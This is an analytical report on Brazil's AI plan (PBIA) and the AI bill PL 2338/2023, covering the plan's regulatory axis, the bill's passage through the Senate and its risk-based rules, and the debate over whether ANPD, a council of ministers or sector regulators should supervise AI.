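# Brazil's AI plan and its AI bill: the regulatory axis of the PBIA and PL 2338/2023

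## The AI plan's regulatory axis and how far it supports the bill

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, or PBIA) is the federal government's programme for funding, developing and using AI between 2024 and 2028. The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would set binding rules for those who develop or use AI in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco proposed the bill, the Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has repeatedly put off its vote. The plan has five parts, or axes. Axis 5 covers "support for the regulatory and governance process of AI", so on paper it is the part that connects the plan to the bill.

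Under Brazil's constitution, only a law can oblige a company or a citizen to do something. The government can use a plan to direct ministries and offer grants and loans, but not to fine companies or give a regulator new powers over them.

A bill proposed by a senator starts in the Senate and, if it passes, goes to the Chamber of Deputies for review. If the Chamber rejects the bill, it dies. If the Chamber approves the same text, the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which accepts or rejects the changes. The AI bill has passed the Senate but has not completed the Chamber's review.

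### Where the plan came from

On 7 March 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Council of Science and Technology (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, here the Council) for the plan. The Council advises the president and includes ministers and representatives of science, universities and industry. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinated the drafting. The work took four months, according to MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the English edition of the final plan. The government presented the result in July 2024. LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national scientific computing laboratory, reported in mid-June 2025 that the final text had recently come out.

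Brazil already had a national AI strategy, EBIA, which MCTI had issued by ministerial order in April 2021 and began to update in 2023. Hugo Valadares, who directs MCTI's department for digital science and technology, told a Senate hearing in October 2025 that the president had instructed the ministry to drop the update and concentrate on a plan with targets and funding (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*, 2025).

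The regulatory axis (Axis 5) has R$103.25 million, or 0.45% of the plan's R$23.03 billion. Business innovation (Axis 4) receives 59.9%, computing infrastructure and AI development (Axis 1) 25.2%, public services (Axis 3) 7.6%, and training (Axis 2) 5.0%. Another 1.9% goes to a set of short-term projects.

### What Axis 5 contains

The axis originally had a more ambitious name, "Regulation and Governance of AI", and seven actions, as the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024) recorded in the minutes of its meeting on 23 July. The minutes single out two elements, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

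A parenthesis in the same minutes gives the axis's later name, "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process", but no reason for the change. Jorge Audy, a councillor from the association of community universities, asked the meeting to rename a different axis, the one on business innovation. The most likely reason is that the Senate was still working on the bill in July 2024, and by calling a programme "regulation" the government would have promised something that only Congress could deliver. This is an inference from the timing, and MCTI still used both names in its slides for the Chamber in August 2025.

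The number of regulatory actions fell as well. *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's slides for its full meeting on 29 July, listed five, and the final plan has the same five, numbered 50 to 54. The plan as a whole also shrank that week, from 62 structuring actions (its term for medium- and long-term measures) to 54, and the training axis alone lost six. But neither the risk assessment method nor the sandboxes has its own action in the final list.

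| Action | Purpose | Budget, 2024–28 | Source of funds | Target set in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50. Guides to responsible AI | Encourage responsible use and adapt global standards to Brazil | R$0.5 million | Ministry of Justice and Public Security | General guide in 3 months, public-sector guide in 6 |
| 51. National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | Research the risks, security and transparency of AI systems | R$40 million | National science fund (FNDCT), as grants | Open within 120 days, risk study 6 months later |
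| 52. Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) | Collect indicators on the development and use of AI | R$11.75 million | FNDCT grants and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee | Launch within 30 days |
| 53. Governance support network, also known as "Política com Ciência" (policy with science) | Build Brazilian research capacity on data and AI governance | R$26 million | FNDCT grants and the Ministry of Education | Set up in 12 months |
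| 54. Network for international debates | Prepare researchers and officials for global AI forums | R$25 million | FNDCT grants | Set up in 12 months |

The grants for the centre and the two networks come from the IA Brasil programme. According to FNDCT's *Termo de Referência*, its mission is to make Brazil a global reference in responsible and trustworthy AI while protecting sovereignty, fundamental rights and jobs.

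The final plan does not include the deadlines in the last column. In its introduction to the five axes, MCTI promises a measurable goal with a deadline for every action. But the Axis 5 entries in the annex list undated "expected impacts" instead, such as greater public trust or stronger global leadership.

### Does the axis back the bill?

The final plan mentions the bill but does not endorse it. MCTI opens its account of Axis 5 by noting that Brazil is debating its regulatory framework through Bill 2338/23. It adds that the country meanwhile has to build public trust and offer guidance "in the absence of specific law". MCTI does not defend the bill's approach, comment on its contents or ask Congress to pass it. Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry supports "a regulatory framework conducive to responsible innovation", a phrase that would fit the Senate's text and a much lighter one equally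 well.

Valadares was warmer before the senators in October 2025 but no more specific, and he did not commit the ministry to a particular version of the bill. He said that MCTI had to work a great deal with both houses on regulation, and he called the discussion of the bill frank and collaborative. He wanted rules that suit scientific development and also curb the technology's excesses. None of the five actions in Axis 5 involves drafting legislation. The executive's most direct contribution is a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, which the president sent to Congress on 8 December 2025 to set up the regulatory system.

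The axis could still give practical help by building what the law would need once in force. The AI bill attaches extra duties to high-risk systems, those that may seriously affect people's rights or safety. Someone will have to judge which systems qualify, test them and check their documentation.

The national centre comes closest to this. MCTI expects it to make AI systems easier to audit and evaluate, and its first product would be a study of AI risks and transparency practices. But it would be a research body, and the plan gives it no power to inspect anyone. The governance network could train people whom regulators might later hire or consult. Together, the two actions have R$66 million, nearly two-thirds of the axis's funding and less than 0.3% of the plan's.

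The rest of the axis has a weaker link to the bill. OBIA's statistics would help lawmakers and regulators see where companies and public bodies use AI, which is useful background for rule-making. The guides offer advice for a period when there is no AI law. The international network, which takes almost a quarter of the axis's budget, is aimed at forums abroad.

Risk assessment methods and sandboxes stood out in the draft of 23 July, and both would have been directly useful to a regulator. The plan now mentions risk assessment methods only in passing. They appear with impact studies in MCTI's description of the programme that contains the guides and the centre, but no action provides for developing them. Sandboxes no longer appear in the axis. Axis 1 does include "test and experimentation environments", but these are part of its computing infrastructure and do not involve relaxing rules under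 a regulator's supervision.

The results so far come from the axis's cheaper actions. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Valadares's slides for the Chamber in August 2025, reports two results for Axis 5, a guide to generative AI in the public sector and OBIA. The guide contains three basic principles and seven good practices, and warns users, for example, against entering sensitive information. OBIA opened in September 2024, slightly behind its 30-day target. The two actions account for about 12% of the axis's budget, and the first is incomplete, since the general guide to ethical and responsible AI is not among the reported results.

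Both networks had missed their 12-month target by then. MCTI planned to launch them in the second half of 2025, once the science fund's annual investment plan was approved. The national centre, the action with the most to offer a future regulator, should have opened within 120 days. Valadares still listed it among the highlights of the axis, but it had the least progress to show and does not appear under deliveries or coming launches.

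Figures for the whole plan look better. In the August slides, 31% of actions were complete or under way, and in October Valadares told senators that the ministry had set 74% in motion. Neither figure is broken down by axis. The August list also predates the planned launches, so it can't show whether the centre or the networks were running by late 2026.

### The Senate committee's evaluation

Each permanent Senate committee has to evaluate a public policy every year, and in 2025 the science committee chose AI. Its rapporteur, the member who writes the report, was Marcos Pontes, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party who had been science minister when MCTI issued EBIA in 2021. His December 2025 report, the Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025), still has a blank where the number of its formal recommendation to the president should go, so it is safest to read it as the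 rapporteur's text and not as a decision of the committee.

Pontes treats EBIA and the PBIA as one national policy, with the strategy setting the direction and the plan carrying it out. He assessed them together against nine criteria he adapted from a framework Senate staff published in 2015. He drew on the official documents, related legislation (above all the AI bill) and the 2025 public hearings.

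Eight of the nine criteria came out as "partially" met:

- **Plans and objectives:** the policy lacks quantified targets and a baseline for measuring progress.
- **Monitoring and evaluation:** it has no formal set of indicators and no timetable for measuring them.
- **Institutionalisation:** it rests on administrative acts, with no dedicated law.
- **Participation:** hearings took place, but no procedure turns their results into priorities.
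- **Organisational capacity:** Brazil has strong AI researchers and too few specialised civil servants.
- **Budget:** no public table links the plan's spending to the federal budget year by year.
- **Coordination:** joint bodies exist without clear powers over the ministries.
- **Accountability:** nobody answers explicitly for the results.

Pontes rated only one criterion, risk management and internal control, as "insufficiently" met. He found that the policy acknowledges ethical, regulatory and operational risks but has no method for managing them, no stress tests and no contingency plans for critical failures. The first version of Axis 5, however, had given prominence to a risk assessment method.

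He makes six recommendations to the executive. He wants a public dashboard of AI indicators, multi-year, results-based funding for AI research centres, and training programmes in the regions with least capacity. He also asks for a permanent interministerial body to coordinate the policy, further rules on algorithmic audits and impact assessments, and incentives for companies that meet ethical and interoperability standards. He concludes that approving the AI bill is urgent. Without it, he argues, the policy depends on instruments that a later government can easily change, and companies and local governments cannot plan around them.

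In this account, the bill supports the plan more than the reverse. Another 2025 Senado Federal document has the same order of priority. It describes the bill as a norm that all AI initiatives in Brazil would have to follow, and notes that MCTI is carrying out EBIA and the PBIA while the Chamber deliberates.

Pontes is right that ministerial orders and plans are a fragile basis for policy, and that only a law can impose duties on private companies. But much of what he found missing does not need an act of Congress. MCTI could publish targets, budget codes and a list of who is responsible for what at any time, and the Council had already published deadlines for every action in Axis 5 in July 2024. His risk criterion also mixes harm from AI systems with failures in carrying out the plan. The bill deals with the former, but has no remedy for a supercomputer that arrives late or a research network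 that never starts.

In some of his criticisms, Pontes also overlooks arrangements that MCTI had described to the Chamber a few months earlier. He found no reference to periodic progress reports, but Valadares had told deputies that a working group on the plan must report every year to the Council and to the interministerial committee for digital transformation. That committee partly fills the role of the coordinating body that Pontes wants, but it only advises the president, so his complaint about weak powers still holds.

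The plan's figures could be read more bluntly than he reads them, as showing that the PBIA is mainly an investment programme with a small regulatory annex. MCTI's own presentation supports this reading. Valadares told senators that most of the money goes to business innovation, and more than half of the total, R$12.72 billion, is credit from public lenders and similar sources. The budget share alone proves little, since writing rules costs far less than building data centres. The plan's governance is stronger evidence. The working group's fifteen members include ministries, development banks and research funders, but not ANPD, the data protection regulator to which the bill would give a central role. In July 2024 the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia proposed a separate chamber for regulation and governance, open to public and private institutions, but the structure that MCTI presented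 to deputies a year later did not include it.

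## What the Senate approved in December 2024

The AI bill is older than the PBIA. In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed PL 21/2020, a short bill consisting mostly of principles, and the jurists were to help the Senate write a replacement. They reported in December 2022, and Pacheco introduced their draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

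### Passage through the Senate

On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the draft and related bills, according to a later Senado Federal report. Carlos Viana chaired the committee, and Eduardo Gomes, of the opposition Liberal Party, was its rapporteur. Gomes presented his first substitute text in June 2024 and revised it in July, on 28 November and on 3 December, while senators proposed 198 amendments. DataGuidance, a legal information service, counts seven versions of his report.

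The committee approved the last version on 5 December, after the party blocs reached a deal, as Brasil de Fato reported in *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December.

Both votes were symbolic, which means the chair asked those in favour to stay as they were and announced the result without a roll call. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* names Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão as senators who opposed the bill in the plenary. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), adds Magno Malta, a member of Gomes's party. Accounts that call the plenary vote unanimous are therefore wrong, though a symbolic vote does not show how many of the other senators were in favour.

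The plenary changed only the wording of Article 44. Of 45 new amendments, one senator withdrew 14 of his own and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. Three party leaderships withdrew their requests for separate votes on particular amendments. The vote also archived the Chamber's own PL 21/2020 and six other bills. Senate staff attached a revised text on 19 December, and the bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

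### How the bill sorts AI systems

Press accounts differ on the number of risk levels. Tersandro Vilela, writing for BSB Capital, counts four: excessive, high, medium and low. BrazilCham's *Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil's Senate* (2025) lists only excessive and high risk, which matches the approved text. Systems outside those two categories have no label but are still subject to the bill's principles and basic rights, which may be why some writers count more levels.

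Article 1 of the bill exempts private, non-commercial use by individuals, systems solely for national defence, and services that only store or transport data. It also exempts research, development and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, although tests in real conditions must comply with the bill.

The **preliminary assessment (Article 12)** is a simplified self-assessment that a company carries out before release to gauge its system's risk. It is optional for most systems, as a "good practice", but according to DataGuidance it remains compulsory for generative and general-purpose AI. Skipping the assessment does not change a system's category, so a company that skips it must still meet the duties for high-risk systems if its system is one.

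**Prohibited uses (Article 13).** The bill bans AI for these purposes:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities, in ways that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights
- predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour
- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- scoring citizens' social behaviour to decide their access to public services and benefits, where a public body does so illegitimately or disproportionately
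- operating autonomous weapons
- identifying people remotely by their biometric features, in real time and in public spaces

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police could still use live facial recognition in criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, to look for missing people, to catch someone in the act of a serious crime or to recapture fugitives. Article 1 also narrows the ban on autonomous weapons by excluding national defence from the law.

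Gomes narrowed the rule on child abuse material between drafts. On 28 November, he wrote in his *Complementação de Voto*, a supplement to his report, that the ban would apply whatever the company's intention. In his next supplement, five days later, he limited it to systems built for that purpose. The later wording probably does not cover a general image generator that some users misuse.

**High risk (Articles 14 to 16).** Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which include safety systems in critical infrastructure, student admissions, hiring and the management of workers, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, court decisions, emotion recognition and border control. Several of these uses count as high-risk only under certain conditions. In education, for example, the software has to be a determining factor in selecting students or judging their progress, which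 excludes administrative tools.

The list is open, so regulators could add uses based on how likely and severe the harm is, considering factors such as discrimination or effects on vulnerable groups. Gomes argued that a closed list would favour companies whose risky products were not on it. In return, he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use.

A general-purpose AI system can perform many different tasks and form part of many other products. Under the bill, its developer must assess its risks before release. If the system poses "systemic risk", the developer must also provide technical documentation and instructions that companies that use the system can understand, among other duties. The bill defines systemic risk as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. It sets no threshold for computing power or number of users, so much would depend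 on how regulators interpret "significant".

### A job applicant's case

If a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring candidates, the software company is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system in their own name or for their own benefit.

The software is high-risk because Article 14 covers recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates. However, a tool that performs a narrow procedural task and does not influence the decision is not high-risk. This exception would probably cover software that only converts CVs into a standard format, but it would not cover software that ranks candidates.

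The chain could also use a general chatbot to rank the CVs. Three amendments would have stopped a change of purpose alone from altering a company's role under the bill. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. An employer that uses a writing assistant for recruitment may therefore take on duties that would otherwise fall on the developer.

Both companies have governance duties that depend on their roles. The developer has to document the system and its safeguards, test its reliability, work to prevent discriminatory bias and give the chain the information it needs to interpret the scores. The chain has to keep records of how the software operates, check its results for errors and discrimination, and have staff who understand the system well enough to intervene. Article 8 waives human oversight if it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate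 effort, but the company must then find an effective alternative.

High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment before they enter the market or service. It covers the system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures to prevent, reduce or reverse harm. The developer or the deployer must carry it out, depending on its role in the chain. For the hiring software, the assessment might examine whether a gap in employment lowers the scores of women who took maternity leave. Regulators would settle the details, and the public would have a say only afterwards.

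Article 5, which applies at every level of risk, gives a rejected applicant the right to know that she is dealing with an AI system, and rights to privacy, protection from unlawful discrimination and the correction of discriminatory bias. If the system is high-risk, Article 6 also lets her ask why the software scored her as it did, contest the result and request human review. The explanation must be free, in plain language and provided within a reasonable time. If the company refuses, she can complain to the responsible authority or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

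These rights have limits. The explanation must respect trade secrets, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The bill leaves the deadline for an answer to the regulator.

Pacheco's original bill, printed as Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), gave people a right to contest any AI decision that had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, whether or not the system was high-risk. In the approved text, the rights in Article 6 depend on whether the system is classified as high-risk. A job applicant would lose them if the employer persuaded the regulator that its software only assists the recruiter.

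Senator Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, used nearly the same example in committee. He warned of people losing a job, or never getting one, without knowing why. His amendments would have made the labour provisions guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. Gomes rejected them, saying that those provisions only guide public policy and that the executive should develop the subject. Article 6 already meets much of Costa's concern, since Article 14 also covers software used to dismiss workers. But his version would have left employers less room to argue that review was impractical.

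### Sanctions and dates

Penalties begin with a warning. A regulator could also publicise the offence, suspend the system, forbid the use of particular databases or bar the company from regulatory sandboxes.

A company's fine can reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, up to a ceiling of R$50 million per offence, which takes effect at revenue of R$2.5 billion. A chain with R$500 million in revenue could pay up to R$10 million, or 2%, while a group with R$50 billion could pay at most 0.1%. The fine is therefore most burdensome for medium-sized companies, although suspension of a product could cost a large one far more. Gomes rejected several attempts by senators to stop regulators from combining penalties for the same conduct.

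Most of the bill's provisions, including those on hiring software, would apply 730 days after its publication as a law. The prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose AI, generative AI and copyright would apply after 180 days.

### What changed to reach the agreement

The largest concessions came in the last two weeks. The table lists the main ones and the senators whose amendments Gomes accepted in whole or in part.

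| Date | Subject | Earlier text | Approved text | Amendments by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November | Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Optional for most systems | Mara Gabrilli |
| 28 November | Large-scale use | A criterion for high risk | Removed | Izalci Lucas |
| 28 November | Person in charge of AI governance | Part of a company's internal structure | Removed | Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira |
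| 28 November | Research and testing | Narrower exemption | Broad exemption before release | Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira |
| 3 December | Internet applications | High-risk | Off the list | Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas |
| 5 December | Risk to information integrity and free expression | A criterion for high risk, plus an article on generative AI | Both removed | Marcos Rogério |
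| 5 December | Circulation of online content | No special protection | Only a specific law may regulate it | Marcos Rogério |

The opposition cared most about speech. The bill describes information integrity as the result of an environment that offers reliable, diverse and accurate information. Rogério, a senator from the Liberal Party, asked who would decide what was reliable and warned of a "ministry of truth". Costa, who spoke before him at the same meeting, had called the dispute artificial. In his view, the passages dealt with companies that make AI products and the accuracy of the information those products give, and had nothing to do with people who share posts.

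Rogério had a point that the term is vague, especially in a criterion that regulators would use to extend the law. But the comparison with a ministry of truth goes too far, because a high-risk label brings assessments, records and rights to an explanation, and does not allow anyone to remove a post.

On 3 December, Gomes kept the information integrity criterion, citing support for the concept at the UN, UNESCO and the G20. But on 5 December he removed it in the name of free expression, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Viana then closed the debate by saying that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity.

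The deletions seem to matter more than one critic suggested to Brasil de Fato. The critic said they might make little difference because information integrity remains among the bill's foundations in Article 2. A foundation helps judges and regulators interpret the law, but the deleted passages would have given regulators a reason to impose duties. The new Article 77 matters even more. In the Pulitzer Center's copy of the amendment, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, the article reserves rules on online content that may affect free expression to specific legislation, and expressly includes AI that moderates or recommends content. Regulators would therefore struggle to put social media algorithms back on the high-risk list without a new law.

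Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, had announced he would reopen these points in the plenary. But every request for a separate vote was withdrawn, so the opposition kept its gains. In exchange, the government got a bill through the Senate with opposition support, and artists kept the copyright protections they had campaigned for.

Industry's main concern was cost. Gomes accepted, for example, that most AI systems use large volumes of data, so a test based on scale could burden nearly all of them. He presented the resulting text as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach, with fewer checks before release and more supervision afterwards. But he rejected industry's requests to limit the duties for general-purpose AI to high-risk uses and to drop the guidelines on protecting workers.

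By 5 December, Gomes counted the banks' federation and São Paulo's industry federation among his supporters, and said the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had indicated "convergence" with the text. The industry federation of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025) later argued that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, and called for clear rules that leave room for innovation.

Supporters of a rights-based law kept the main provisions they wanted: prohibited uses, impact assessments, and rights to an explanation and human review. They also blocked two amendments. One would have deleted the ban on live biometric identification, and the other would have taken court software off the high-risk list if a human supervised it. Gomes argued against the second, noting that supervisors may trust a system's results too readily.

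Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, backed the 28 November version in *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), despite what it called setbacks for workers. It also called the pressure from powerful industries extremely worrying. Gomes counted the digital rights coalition Direitos na Rede among the bill's supporters. By August 2025, with the bill in the Chamber, Direitos na Rede (2025) was proposing new wording for the article on preliminary assessment.

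## Who should supervise AI: the data protection agency, a council of ministers or sector regulators

The Senate's version of the AI bill gave a network of regulators, centred on ANPD, the data protection agency, the job of writing the detailed rules, inspecting companies and imposing penalties. A year later the government proposed a council of ministers above ANPD. Neither version was in force in July 2026, when Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote on the bill would wait until after that year's elections.

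### What ANPD is and what it can handle

The ANPD enforces Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. The government created it within the presidency in December 2018, and it began work in November 2020 with 36 appointed posts and no permanent staff. It became a separate public body in 2022.

On 17 September 2025 President Lula turned the data protection authority into a regulatory agency through Provisional Measure 1.317. A provisional measure takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The Chamber approved this one on 9 February 2026 and Congress finished adopting it on 24 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1.317 entered into force*. Lula signed it the next day as Law 15.352.

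The general law on regulatory agencies now applies to ANPD. The president chooses the agency's five directors and Congress confirms them, for terms of five years instead of four. *Estrutura Regimental da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Presidência da República, 2026), the decree containing the agency's new statutes, links it to the Ministry of Justice but gives it functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy.

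Staff have arrived more slowly. ANPD had a workforce of 218 in September 2025, including contractors and interns, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, by its president, Ortunho Junior (2025). Most employees are on loan from other public bodies. The new law created 200 posts for data protection specialists (Diário Oficial da União, 2026). In May 2026, ANPD was still asking the government for the public exam it needs to fill them, according to MLex's *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam* (2026). ANPD also expected up to 213 temporary workers during 2026. If all these people join, its workforce will almost triple.

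Many of them already have other work to do. Law 15.211/2025, the children's online protection law, took effect on 17 March 2026. It gives digital platforms duties on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. ANPD has to write the technical standards and enforce them. A 2026 decree on Brazil's framework law for the internet added to ANPD's tasks.

ANPD was behind even before these duties began. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) reports that it planned to publish two items from its regulatory agenda in 2025 and published none, although it held five public consultations. It concluded no sanction proceedings that year. The six it closed in 2024 had taken 609 days on average, up from 474 days for those closed in 2023. ANPD has a larger budget for 2026 but may struggle to spend it, since in 2025 it carried out only about a third of its planned purchases, against a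 target of 80%.

ANPD has some practical experience with AI. In 2025 it launched a pilot regulatory sandbox for AI and data protection, a kind of instrument that no longer appears in Axis 5 of the PBIA.

### The Senate's version of the system

The AI bill would create a national system, the SIA, to coordinate the bodies that regulate AI. In April 2024 Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, proposed leaving the choice of coordinator to the executive. ANPD proposed itself for the role in May. By 18 June the committee's draft named it as coordinator, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*, and the approved text does the same.

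The SIA's other members are the sectoral authorities and two advisory bodies: a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). The sectoral authorities are existing federal regulators, such as the Central Bank, Anvisa for health products and Anatel for telecommunications.

ANPD would write general rules that bind everyone, covering, for example, what companies disclose about their AI systems, how they prepare impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. Sectoral authorities would write specific rules for their own markets, list the high-risk uses in their fields, receive the impact assessments, inspect companies and punish offences. ANPD would publish a combined list of high-risk systems and could audit such systems in any sector.

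Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, ANPD would do all of this as residual regulator. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete that role because they thought it created overlapping powers and concentrated too much authority. Gomes clarified the wording but kept the role, replying that it filled a gap. Without it, no authority would enforce the bill's duties on companies in unregulated fields.

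### Defect of initiative

Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose some kinds of bill, including those that create executive bodies or give them new duties. When a member of Congress proposes such a measure, the resulting law has a "defect of initiative" (*vício de iniciativa*). Courts can strike down the affected provisions even if the president has signed the law.

The AI bill is open to this objection because it was proposed by a senator, Pacheco, and gives new duties to ANPD and other executive agencies. The rules for companies might survive a challenge, but a company facing a fine could argue that the regulator never validly received the power to impose it.

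According to the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2026), the government sent Congress the companion bill, PL 6237/2025, in December 2025 to avoid this problem. The ministers are less direct in their explanatory memorandum, where they refer to the AI bill's progress and say it is "necessary and opportune" for the executive to propose how it should organise itself.

The companion bill has only 14 articles and depends on the AI bill. It gives regulators the power to punish but lists no penalties, and it refers to obligations "provided in this Law" though it contains hardly any for companies. If Congress passed it alone, Brazil's supervisory system would have few rules to enforce.

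### What the companion bill would change

The government's bill repairs the defect and, as Marques Junior (2025) noted, also changes what the AI bill provides. Its main addition is the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD. Under Article 1, the council is the highest body for formulating, coordinating and supervising national AI policy. The government's bill does not name the ministries or set voting rules.

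Under Article 2, the CBIA would approve strategic guidelines for regulation that ANPD and the sectoral authorities would have to implement. It would also guide the coordination of sectoral powers and could require regulators to open a review of the high-risk list. Its remit would include industrial policy, research and the effects of AI on workers.

| Question | AI bill, Senate text | Companion bill |
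|---|---|---|
| Who leads the system? | ANPD | CBIA, on which ANPD has one seat |
| Who writes general binding rules? | ANPD, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA | ANPD, after consulting the SIA and under CBIA guidelines |
| Where is ANPD the residual regulator? | Economic activities with no sector regulator | Economic and social activities with no sector regulator |
| Who adds high-risk uses? | Sectoral authorities, under ANPD's general guidance | Sectoral authorities, or ANPD as residual regulator |
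| Who can audit high-risk systems? | Sectoral authorities in their fields, ANPD in any field | Sectoral authorities, or ANPD as residual regulator |
| Who counts as a sectoral authority? | Federal bodies that already regulate a sector | Those the executive names by decree or similar act |

ANPD would keep most of its rule-making power. Article 5 even lists the subjects of its general rules only as examples, whereas the Senate's text has a closed list. Another clause in the Senate's text, however, allows ANPD to issue general rules on AI. Before issuing a rule, ANPD would have to consult the other SIA members, but their opinions would not be binding.

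Article 7 sets the procedure for classifying new uses as high-risk. The regulator must consider how likely and severe the harm is, using criteria that include the effects on fundamental rights, children, health and cybersecurity, and whether the damage can be repaired. It must also analyse the impact of the change, hear the people and businesses concerned, and allow a transition period. Only the sectoral authorities, ANPD and the CBIA can formally propose a new high-risk use, though others may ask them to.

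Article 8 gives the sectoral authorities, and ANPD as residual regulator, the daily work of writing specific rules, handling complaints, ordering audits, reclassifying systems and punishing offences. These regulators could also designate general-purpose AI as having "material relevance", a term the companion bill does not define. The AI bill uses "systemic risk", so Congress would have to reconcile the two terms.

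### A bank and a chatbot

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan. The AI bill's high-risk list includes access to essential services, and the Central Bank would have to specify whether and when that covers credit. If the model is high-risk, then under the Senate's text ANPD would write the general rules for the bank's impact assessment. The Central Bank would write the rules specific to credit, receive the assessment, inspect the bank and impose any fine. ANPD could also audit the model.

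Under the companion bill, the Central Bank would still write the specific rules, inspect and punish. But the CBIA's guidelines would apply to its work on AI, which is awkward because the bank has had legal autonomy since 2021. ANPD would lose its general power to audit the model and could join an investigation with the Central Bank only if there were well-founded suspicion of a violation. ANPD would keep its powers under the LGPD, which already lets people request a review of fully automated credit decisions.

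The impact assessment could also bring ANPD and the Central Bank into conflict. Article 5 lets ANPD set the "procedures" for preparing it, and Article 8 lets the Central Bank set the criteria, procedures and timetable for updating it in banking. If ANPD required lenders to test for racial bias one way and the Central Bank another, a bank would need to know which rule took precedence. General rules bind the sectoral authorities, but the two regulators could still disagree about how far a general rule extends.

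A chatbot that people use for companionship has no sector regulator, so under both bills ANPD would write the specific rules as well as the general ones, and would inspect and punish the company. The companion bill would add the CBIA's guidelines. If a charity offered the chatbot free of charge, its lawyers might argue that this was not an "economic activity" and that ANPD therefore had no residual power under the Senate's text. The companion bill would close this possible gap by referring to "social" activities.

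It is less clear who would supervise other products. Retail has no dedicated federal regulator, but the labour ministry inspects employers, so both the ministry and ANPD might claim authority over a supermarket's hiring software.

### The case for an independent centre

In *PL 2338* (2024), its proposals to the Senate committee, ANPD argued that it was the most suitable coordinator because data protection, like AI, spans the public and private sectors, and because it already had technical and regulatory expertise. It asked the Senate to require a coordinator free of hierarchical subordination, with financial autonomy and fixed terms for its directors, partly because the coordinator would also have to regulate the government. ANPD obtained most of these guarantees when it became an agency in 2025, but the government proposed the CBIA less than three months later.

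At a Senate hearing, ANPD's representative also opposed creating an authority for each new technology. The representative said ANPD had learned "in our own flesh" what it meant to start from nothing, but conceded that its team was still small.

Data Privacy Brasil wanted a stronger ANPD than the Senate had approved. Its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) warned that the Senate's division of powers would produce conflicting rules and legal uncertainty. Under its proposals, sectoral authorities could regulate only within parameters that ANPD had set. ANPD would have priority in opening investigations, could revise a sectoral authority's high-risk classifications and would have the final administrative say on what the law means.

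That would largely solve the bank's problem with competing procedures. But it would also put ANPD above regulators that know their markets far better than it does, and could delay their work until ANPD issued its parameters, which could take a long time given its output in 2025.

### The case for the sectoral authorities

A legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil itself commissioned takes a more moderate line. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, calls an AI "super agency" unworkable because no single body could master uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and managing road traffic. Palma adds that the companies it regulated could capture it more easily. Sectoral authorities, in contrast, have technical expertise and regular contact with the businesses they supervise.

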